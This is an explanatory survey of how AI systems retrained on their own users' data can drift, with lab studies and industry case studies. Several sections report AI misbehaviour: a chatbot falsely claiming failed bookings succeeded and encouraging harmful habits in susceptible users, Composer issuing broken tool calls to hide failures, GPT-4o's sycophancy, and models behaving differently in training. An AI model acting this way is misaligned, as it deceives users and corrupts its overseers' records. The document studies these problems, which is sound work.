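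People are also missing from the records for different reasons. A lender turns people away because it expects to lose money on them, and Monedo's random sample suggests that it was often right. People who give up on a speech recogniser haven't been screened out, and may be exactly the customers its developer wants. High default rates among rejected borrowers therefore show that the people missing from the records can be very different from those who remain, but not how an AI product would do with the people it has lost.

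When AI companies randomly assign users to different versions of a product, the versions are somewhat like lenient and strict judges. A version that keeps more users than another has records on some who would have left under the other, so the company can see how well the product serves them. But companies can only assign people who have already arrived, so even a version that keeps everyone provides no data on people who never tried the product.

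## Laboratory experiments on preference data shaped by the model

A chatbot's developer gets no feedback on answers the chatbot never gave, just as a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Laboratory experiments can isolate this part of the retraining loop because researchers control what the model produces and usually what its users prefer.

### How a rare response loses its evidence

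Suppose a model answers in a rare style 1% of the time and in a common style otherwise. Its developer collects 10,000 comparisons, each between two answers drawn at random. About 198 of them (10,000 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99) compare the rare style with the common one. If the model uses the rare style only 0.1% of the time, that number falls to about 20. Nearly all the other comparisons are between two answers in the common style, so they give the developer no direct evidence about the rare one.

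Suppose people prefer the rare style 60% of the time. The chance that it wins fewer than half of its comparisons is about 0.2% with 198 comparisons and 13% with 20.

The effect on the next version depends on how far training can move the model. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the version that training starts from. If *λ* is the weight of this penalty, the policy that best balances reward against penalty is

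$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where *π*(*y*) is the probability of response *y* and *r*(*y*) is its score from the reward model. If the scores match the recorded wins and losses, training multiplies the odds of the rare style by (wins/losses)<sup>1/*λ*</sup>. The table shows the result when the rare style starts at 0.1% and *λ* is 0.1.

| Wins for the rare style in 20 comparisons | Its share in the next version | Comparisons with the common style in the next 10,000 |
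|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.5% | About 1,030 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 9 | 0.013% | About 3 |
| 8 | 0.002% | Probably none |

If chance makes the style look better than it is, the next version of the model produces more of it, and new comparisons correct the mistake. But if the style looks worse than it is, the next version hardly produces it, which leaves the developer almost no evidence to correct the mistake.

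A heavier penalty slows this down. With *λ* = 1, nine wins would cut the share only from 0.1% to 0.08%. Real reward models also extrapolate from similar responses, and a developer can choose which pairs to compare instead of drawing them at random.

### Preference collapse

Less popular responses can disappear even when the reward model is perfect. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider two responses, the first preferred by 51% of people and the second by 49%. The first gets a slightly higher score, so a policy that only maximises reward gives it every time.

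The penalty prevents this but biases the new policy toward what the reference policy already does. If 60% of people prefer the rare style, the reference policy uses it 1% of the time and *λ* is 1, the formula above implies that the new policy will use it only 1.5% of the time. If the reference policy never uses it, the new one won't either, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where training nearly eliminates the responses a minority prefers.

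Researchers looked for the conditions for collapse in two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two responses to each prompt. The reference policy often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because comparing the probabilities of two exact responses doesn't show how often the model uses each style. A long answer is usually much less probable than a short one as an exact string of words, even if the model often gives long answers.

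Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety. The best policy then gives each of two responses as often as people prefer it, so a 51–49 split in preferences produces a 51–49 split in answers. Applying the bonus to all responses made OPT-1.3B's text far less fluent, so they limited it to responses that the reference policy was already reasonably likely to give. This version reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But the usual penalty still applies to responses that the reference policy rarely gives, which are the most at risk.

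It isn't obvious that a model should match preferences in this way. If 90% of people want one answer and 10% want another, always giving the first satisfies 90% of them. Matching satisfies only 82% on average (0.9² + 0.1²), because the model's answer doesn't depend on who is asking. But matching sometimes gives the minority what they want, and it keeps their answer in the data. After matching, 18% of random pairs of the model's answers would contain both answers, compared with none if the model always gave the majority's answer.

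### The dispute over average utility

Preference collapse concerns how often a model gives each answer, while Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examine how much its users benefit on average. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with *β* times the difference in utility in place of the difference in scores. A higher *β* makes choices more consistent. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a policy could achieve while staying close to the reference policy to the average utility that training achieves.

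Some loss is unavoidable because a comparison shows which response someone preferred but not how strongly. A few people with strong preferences and many with weak ones can produce the same win rates as a population with no preference. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about *β*/2.

However, Gölz and colleagues proved that distortion can grow exponentially with *β* in standard preference training. Their proof uses a construction with three responses, and the figures below are direct calculations for one case of it, with *β* = 5.

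| Response | Utility for the majority (97%) | Utility for the minority (3%) | Average utility | Wins against *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| *c* | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | |

Training goes wrong in four steps:

1. The preference data come from a source that produces *c* about 150 times as often as *a* or *b*. Nearly all comparisons involving *a* or *b* are therefore against *c*.
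2. *b* wins slightly more of these than *a* does, so the reward model gives *b* the higher score. In direct comparisons *a* would beat *b* 71% of the time, but such comparisons are too rare to change the result.
3. The reference policy almost never produces *c*, and the new policy has to stay close to it. Training can therefore do little except choose between *a* and *b*.
4. It chooses *b*, which gives less than a sixth of the average utility of *a*.

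With *β* = 10, a minority of one person in 5,000 is enough to cause the same mistake, and *b* is then 500 times worse than *a*. This is almost the reverse of preference collapse, since here the majority loses out to a tiny minority.

Gölz and colleagues also examined Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote. Its distortion is at most about *β*/2, wherever the comparisons come from. But they left open how standard training performs when the preference data come from the reference policy.

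Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, answer that question for a version of standard training that limits how extreme the reward scores can be. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) When the two sources match, distortion grows only in proportion to *β*, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. When they differ, it grows roughly as *βB* in a representative case, where *B* is the natural logarithm of the maximum ratio between a response's frequencies in the two sources. If that ratio is ten, *B* ≈ 2.3. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch and describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

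The two results are compatible, and the second is reassuring for developers who use on-policy data, because those data come from nearly the same source as the reference policy. It is less reassuring for people whom the model already serves badly. Gölz and colleagues define distortion by comparing a policy only with others close to the reference policy, so a policy that fails a group can still have low distortion if the reference policy almost never gives the answers that group needs. They also assume that the people who make the comparisons are a fair sample of those whose utility counts. If dissatisfied users have left, the guarantee covers the average utility of those who stayed.

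### Choosing outputs over many rounds

Repeated training can turn a small preference among people into a large one in the model. Suppose in each round people see a large batch of a model's outputs and select some for the next training set, with a 51–49 preference for one of two styles. If the styles start equally common, selection multiplies the odds of the favoured style by 51/49 each round. Its share reaches 88% after 50 rounds and 98% after 100, even though people still prefer it by only 51–49.

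Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, prove a similar result for a model's owner and its public, who take turns selecting outputs. In the long run, only the outputs that both rate highest survive. If there are none, the owner's favourites survive, and the public can only choose among those. A later paper by the same group, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), shows that variety can survive under certain conditions if the selection uses several reward functions. So it matters whether the people selecting outputs still include those with unusual tastes.

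More human selection can also make a model worse when models train on one another's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show this for two models in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. In earlier theory about a single model, more selection always brought its output closer to what people wanted. Suppose selection makes a caption-writing model one point more accurate but also makes its captions shorter. An image model then trains on the shorter captions and produces simpler images. If training on those images lowers the caption model's accuracy by 1.5 points, the extra selection leaves it half a point less accurate overall.

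The researchers tested the idea with two models that generated small pictures of ten kinds of object. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. In each round, both models trained on 8,000 pictures, half of them real and half selected from the models' own output. The researchers then added 2,000 selected pictures to the warm model's training set, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%. Once the models had stopped changing, the researchers measured each model's alignment as its average score under its own users' colour preference.

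The effect of the extra selection depended on how much of the warm model's generated data came from the cool model. In the four settings where this share was 30% or less, extra selection improved the warm model's score. In one setting with a larger share, it lowered the score because more of the added pictures came from the cool model, which was trained to please people with the opposite taste. When each model was trained heavily on the other's pictures, both scored badly and extra selection made little difference.

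In this experiment, a formula based on hue chose the pictures, and no people took part. Some of the models ended up producing almost monochrome images. Zhang, Wei and Zhang present it as a stress test, which is a fair description. It shows that more selection doesn't always help, but it doesn't show how often more selection does harm in practice.

In a second experiment, one small language model summarised long articles, another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Each model's score on its own task barely changed, but its score on the other model's kind of text improved. A developer who tested only the original task would have missed the improvement.

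*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that training on preferences can also amplify a bias the model already has.

### Training on users' ratings

People can't rate what they don't see, and they can also give high ratings to responses that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and striking example of the second problem, using simulated users.

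The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, a second language model supplied the users' ratings, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics.

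When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, for example, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some users susceptible. In the conversations about personal problems, these users had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. The other users rated sensible advice higher. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while behaving well with the others.

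An average can easily hide this behavior. If 2% of users were susceptible, a chatbot that gave harmful advice to all of them and nobody else would do so in only 2% of conversations. Standard benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) didn't reveal the problem either, since the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and instead began talking users out of booking.

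Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't peculiar to Llama. But all these models are old and fairly small, and no real users took part. The closest evidence from people that they cite is a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, but not the finding about a targeted minority of users.

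Later work suggests that the timing of feedback matters. *RLHS* (2025), a related study rather than a replication, compares ratings based on a guess about the outcome with ratings given after seeing a simulated outcome. Immediate ratings can reward misleading answers, and models trained on the later ratings served users' real interests better. A company that collects ratings from its users may have trouble getting these later ratings, because someone who discovers that their booking never existed may leave without rating anything.

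### Telling careful users from careless ones

Users are often the best judges of answers to their own questions, but nobody checks whether they read both answers before choosing. When both answers come from the same model, careful and careless users each pick the first about half the time, so these totals can't tell them apart. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get round this by taking the two answers from different models, A and B, where A is usually better. They assume that user *j* picks A's answer with probability

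$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu_j - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Here *μ*<sub>j</sub> is how often people in general would prefer A's answers on this user's questions. The user's attentiveness, *η*<sub>j</sub>, runs from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for a perfect annotator. If *μ*<sub>j</sub> is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks A 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60% and a careless one 50%. Over 100 comparisons, the fully attentive and careless users' totals would usually differ clearly, but over ten they often wouldn't.

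Cai and Li estimate users' attentiveness with an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It calculates how attentive each user probably is, given the current estimate of how attentiveness varies across all users, and then updates that estimate. The developer keeps only the labels from users who seem attentive enough. In Cai and Li's experiments, this filtering improved the models trained on the labels.

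The choices alone can't determine both unknowns. Someone who picks A 60% of the time might be fully attentive with *μ* = 0.6, or only 20% attentive with *μ* = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that *μ* is known and the same for everyone. They suggest that experts could estimate it by labelling a few tens of examples, although with 30 examples the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

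The assumption that *μ* is the same for everyone is a particular problem for underserved groups. Suppose a new version, model A, is better in English but no better in Welsh. A careful Welsh speaker would pick each model about half the time and be indistinguishable from someone choosing at random. The filter would then discard the labels of a group that may already be scarce in the data. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking account of their questions when *μ* varies. Either could solve the problem, but only if the developer knows which groups to separate and has enough comparisons from each.

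### What simulated users can't establish

Simulated users are cheap, and researchers can expose them to advice that would be unethical to try on real people. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks in which an AI agent helped a user, found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. Simulators built on more capable language models weren't necessarily more realistic. A simulation with such users would tend to underestimate the dissatisfaction that makes people leave.

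Simulated users may also be too similar to one another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they fell far short of the range of real behaviour, missing some common patterns and inventing others. Combining simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing the gap. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), language models simulating users tend to be predictable, cooperative and well organised. Real users who struggle to explain what they want, or who write in an unusual dialect, are therefore likely to be missing from the simulation as well as from the developer's logs.

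Imitating current users more accurately would still leave some questions open. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure in their experiment, so it doesn't show how many real people are susceptible. Nobody in these experiments could stop using the model. A researcher could add a rule for leaving, but would have to assume the rate at which simulated users left. To find out how many people leave, and whether a retrained model drives away more of them, researchers need records of real people, including some who have already left.

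## Observations of deployed systems trained on their users

Several companies that retrain their products on live use have published accounts of the results, so there is some evidence from real users as well as simulated ones. Most of it comes from A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns some users to a new version and others to the current one, then compares the two groups. These tests are good evidence of how well a new version suits the people who use the product that week, but they don't include people who had already left.

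### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta runs a service on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger where people create AI characters and chat with them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind it, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. Meta filters the conversations that people had with the latest version and picks a varied sample.
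2. Trained annotators compare alternative responses in those conversations. They also chat with the characters themselves and compare two responses at each turn.
3. Meta fits reward models to these comparisons and uses them to train the next version.
4. It runs a seven-day A/B test of that version against the current one, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

When someone quits, Meta therefore loses examples of what that person talked about, but not a vote on which answer was better.

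The two main measures in the tests are engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of days a person used the service, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used it at all. The table also gives each version's win rate, which is how often a reward model scores that version's response above the previous version's for the same prompt.

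| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

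Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as gains on both measures. By their own figures, seven releases raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both, and both gains were statistically significant in only four. Some of the improvement came from new features. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, and version 10 let characters send pictures unprompted.

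Depth can rise when people leave. Suppose 60 out of 100 people send 5 messages a week each and the other 40 send 50 each, so the average is 23. If a new version drives away 30 of the light users and nobody else changes, the average among the remaining 70 rises to almost 31. Breadth would fall, so a company that checks both measures could notice the loss, but only if the 30 people left during the test.

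If they left earlier, no later test would include them. In the speech recogniser example, an A/B test on the 925 remaining users would have favoured version B, which was worse for minority speakers. A series of tests could therefore succeed while the product gets steadily worse for people who no longer use it. Meta's results are consistent with either this or a product that gets better for everyone.

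### Version 12

Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic, which comes from Meta's own testers and contractors. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval: −5.6% to −0.2%).

Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Training that goes too far in pursuit of high scores produces responses unlike those people have compared, which score well only because the reward model is inaccurate on them. Because of this failure, the company now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and aims to keep win rates around 60% and below 65%.

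The gap looks like the better of the two warning signs. Version 14's win rate on user traffic was 68.1%, well over the limit, yet it had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 was also over the limit and did well. Version 12's gap was 27 percentage points, while no other version's was more than 11. Still, a company can't learn much about warning signs from a single failure.

The internal conversations were useful because they came from outside the user base. Judged on user traffic alone, version 12 would have looked like Meta's best model so far. But testers and contractors do not represent the people who left, so their conversations might not reveal a fault that affects only those people.

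### Reward models that go out of date

Meta also tested how well old reward models judge new conversations. It trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons collected up to a certain date, and tested them on four batches of data. The table covers the interactive comparisons, in which annotators chatted with the character themselves. It gives the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the annotator's preferred response higher. Guessing would get 50%.

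| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November 2024 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Within a month, the September model was no better than guessing. Reward models did somewhat better on later comparisons from finished conversations, getting 56% to 62% correct.

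Nie and colleagues suggest that live conversations either change more from one batch to the next or are harder to judge. Another possible reason is that Meta released three new versions of the chatbot between late September and December, so annotators were probably comparing different kinds of response. The product's new features, and possibly a change in its users, may also have contributed. A reward model may also do well on its own batch partly because the test comparisons share characters or annotators with the training data. If so, the drop on later batches makes the model seem to become outdated faster than it does.

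It is less likely that people came to dislike what they used to like. If they had, training on newer comparisons should have made the reward models worse on the older batches, but it didn't.

Annotators also often disagree, which limits how high any of these figures can go. In a separate experiment with three annotators per pair, a reward model without the new training agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 59% of the time, and training on the new data barely changed that. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. A test with one judgement per pair can therefore miss real improvements, although this wouldn't by itself make old reward models score worse than new ones.

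Recent data are also better for training the chatbot. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from users of the latest version and the other on prompts from users of earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. So a company that wants to please its current users has good reason to prefer their latest conversations, even though older ones may be its only record of people who have quit. Meta still kept the old comparisons when it trained new reward models.

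### Why Meta doesn't train directly on user reactions

A company could skip the annotators and train on what users do. Meta built models to predict five reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up largely agreed with the annotators' preferences. Nie and colleagues nevertheless decided against using them as direct targets in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

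- People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often give one to the final answer. The prediction therefore favours long answers over useful questions.
- People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or saying goodnight. The prediction therefore favours flattery.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, get a different mix of positive and negative reactions from others, such as making pictures. A model can predict reactions by recognising the use, without judging the response.
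- A reaction often reflects the person's mood or satisfaction earlier in the conversation instead of the latest response.

Version 12's failure also influenced the decision. Meta now uses its predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores when it chooses which sample responses to train on.

The first of these signals comes closest to recording a departure, since a person who gives up on the chatbot stops replying. But so does a person who got what they wanted, and the two records look the same. Someone who leaves for good also adds only one such record, while a satisfied regular adds new ones every day.

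### A coding model that hid its failures

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a much faster loop at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. It collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from use of the current version, turns the reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs it through a set of tests and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short partly so that the data stays on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being updated.

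In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses took 10.3% less time. Jackson and colleagues do not report the test's length or margins of error. Most users react within an hour of an edit, so the rewards can reflect whether the code looked right at first, but not whether it caused problems a month later or whether the user eventually cancelled.

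Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which must be in the correct format. At first, Cursor discarded training examples with an invalid call, so these calls never led to a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

The broken call can become more likely even though it gets no reward. On a hard task, most of the model's real attempts fail, and training makes each of them less likely. Training doesn't directly change the probability of the broken call, but the probabilities of all the model's possible outputs must add up to one, so the broken call's probability rises as the others fall.

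An invented example shows the effect on the company's records. Suppose Composer gets 100 tasks and would succeed at 90% of the 70 easier ones and 20% of the 30 harder ones.

| | Tries every task | Issues a broken call on every hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the training data | 100 | 70 |
| Successes | 69 | 63 |
| Success rate in the data | 69% | 90% |

The model helps fewer people, but its recorded success rate rises 21 points. A lender that refuses difficult applicants has similar records, but in this case training rewarded the policy for keeping its own bad outcomes out of them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

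A user who quits is missing from the data in much the same way as a discarded example, but this gap is harder to fix. Cursor still had the broken calls and only needed to label them, whereas a company can count a departure as a failure only if it knows that the person has left and why. Cursor's account contains no evidence that Composer learned to drive difficult users away. To learn that, Composer would have needed a reward that depended on their absence within those five hours.

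A second, less obvious fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it better to stop asking, and the rate of edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Meta had the opposite problem, because its thumbs-up predictions undervalued clarifying questions.

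### What real users expose

Cursor prefers live data because a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it. Jackson and colleagues add that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and react badly if it isn't, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. Their colleague Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that another reason is that the model can sometimes detect a fake environment, and that it behaves differently in training than in real use.

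The laboratory comparisons of simulated and real users support the first point. But the broken tool calls happened with real users, because the company discarded the evidence that would have exposed them. Live use reveals a fault only if the people affected still use the system, react to the fault, and have their reactions recorded as a failure. Faults in simulated tasks can also be found without users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model that trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In one task, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature but instead recovered part of it from a leftover cache file, which Cursor discovered through automated monitoring.

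User feedback can also lead developers to fix problems that training alone wouldn't. Cognition, another maker of coding agents, heard from users that its bug-finding model kept reporting false bugs, which it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. The model had no efficient way to do that, so the company added search tools and retrained it.

Cursor's earlier live training of Tab, a feature that suggests code as people type, shows how a success rate can mislead even when no one does anything wrong. According to ZenML, a software company with a database of AI case studies, the retrained model showed 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. However, Cursor gets no feedback on suggestions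 the model withholds, so if the model wrongly stopped making suggestions in an unusual programming language, Cursor would see no rejections that could alert it to the mistake.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

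OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no results for the ratings alone, so we don't know how much they contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company reached a firmer conclusion internally, that it had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

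The tests before release mostly came out well:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Experts who chatted with the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test than to the experts and released the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

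Here, a version that OpenAI judged to be worse for its users made them return more often. This does not fit the assumption, in mathematical models of departure, that worse service drives people away. High retention can therefore be a symptom of worse service. Similarly, the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment rewarded a chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits.

The test users' approval can be consistent with the complaints after release, because an A/B test with aggregate measures can show that most people mildly prefer a version that a minority strongly dislikes. OpenAI also admits that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy in enough detail.

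In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the later account, it said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good, give more weight to experts' impressions, and invite some users to try new versions early.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model, in August 2025. Some users found it cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that it wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

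The episode is good evidence that one round of training on user ratings, combined with other changes, can make a model worse in a way that doesn't show in users' behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it provides little evidence about the effects of repeated rounds.

### A habit that outlasted its cause

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why several generations of its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Much of it came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

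The reward that OpenAI used to train the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins. The model then began mentioning them without the personality too, and OpenAI used some of the model's answers to train later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

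User ratings didn't cause this, so it isn't an example of learning from current users. It does show that data can carry a trait into the next model after the original reason for the trait has gone. OpenAI could trace a distinctive word through its records, but a gradual loss of skill in a rarely used dialect would be much harder to spot because there is no single word to count.

### Diversity in ChatGPT conversations

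The evidence so far concerns changes in the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes in what people write to the models. The paper suggests that a chatbot learns its users' beliefs, strengthens them by repeating them with apparent authority, and then learns the strengthened beliefs in the next round. In the classification by Pagan and colleagues, this is an individual loop because it changes the users.

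They first show how this could happen in a mathematical model. Each of *n* users gathers evidence about some quantity and consults an AI that has learned from all of them. A user takes the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that user already believed, so the same evidence counts twice. Let *λ*<sub>1</sub> be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and *λ*<sub>2</sub> the weight each user gives to the AI's. If

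$$n\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1,$$

the errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group is certain not to settle on the truth. With 100 users, weights of just over one tenth are enough. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee this result.

They then analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a free website over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broader clusters above. Their main measure of diversity is

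$$D = 1 - \frac{\log E\big[\,|T| \,/\, |T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|},$$

where |*T*| is the number of concepts in the tree, and |*T*<sub>uv</sub>| is the number in the smallest cluster that contains both of two concepts drawn at random from the conversations. If most pairs have nothing in common except the whole tree, *D* is close to 1. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shares a cluster of 1,000, *D* is 0.5. The main analysis covers only concepts to do with morality, politics or religion.

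Diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity also turned abruptly downward after each of the three testable dates when the website switched to a newer version of the same model. An abrupt change is stronger evidence of an effect from the switches than a slow decline would be, because most other influences change gradually.

The result doesn't hold equally well for every measure. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six ways of measuring diversity showed a statistically significant fall, and one pointed slightly upward. There are also several rival explanations:

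- The new version may have been better or worse at certain tasks, so people used it for different things. This would change their messages even if OpenAI had never trained on any user's data.
- Different people may have used the website after the switch. If those with unusual interests left, diversity would fall without anyone's beliefs changing.
- Something else may have happened at about the same time. Qiu and colleagues say that their method is vulnerable to this and that they don't know why the drops occurred.

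To address the second explanation, they followed individual users and allowed for differences in language, time and other factors. All six measures fell after version switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07). This check covered only the most active 1% of users, so it can't show what happened to people who tried the site a few times and left, including any with uncommon views whom a new version drove away.

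The researchers also can't confirm that the feedback loop they describe was closed, because they don't know whether OpenAI trained on these conversations. They assume that the conversations resemble ChatGPT use in general. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots, which would be more conclusive than another analysis of old logs.

### Longer tests and missing groups

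A few companies have tested retrained systems for longer than a week. *SalesLoop* (2026) reports a 160-day A/B test of a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff and learns from the results. Sales rose by 4.7% in one Chinese province and 8.7% in another. The feedback took longer to have an effect in the first province, so a seven-day test could easily have missed the effect there. But the test covered only people already on the company's list. If staff mostly call people ranked near the top, they won't find out who near the bottom would have bought.

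Frequent retraining can also help current users. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the shopping site Taobao. In a ten-day test, daily updates from users' clicks raised the share of suggestions that people clicked. In a separate 30-day test of the whole system, 3.73% more users came back within a week.

*SERM* (2026), which describes a search model trained on streams of user queries, reports a 0.0359% gain in retention over 14 days. The gain is statistically significant, but a small group could still have had a large loss. Suppose all groups start with the same retention. If it fell by a tenth in a group that makes up 1% of users, a 0.14% gain among everyone else would produce the same overall figure.

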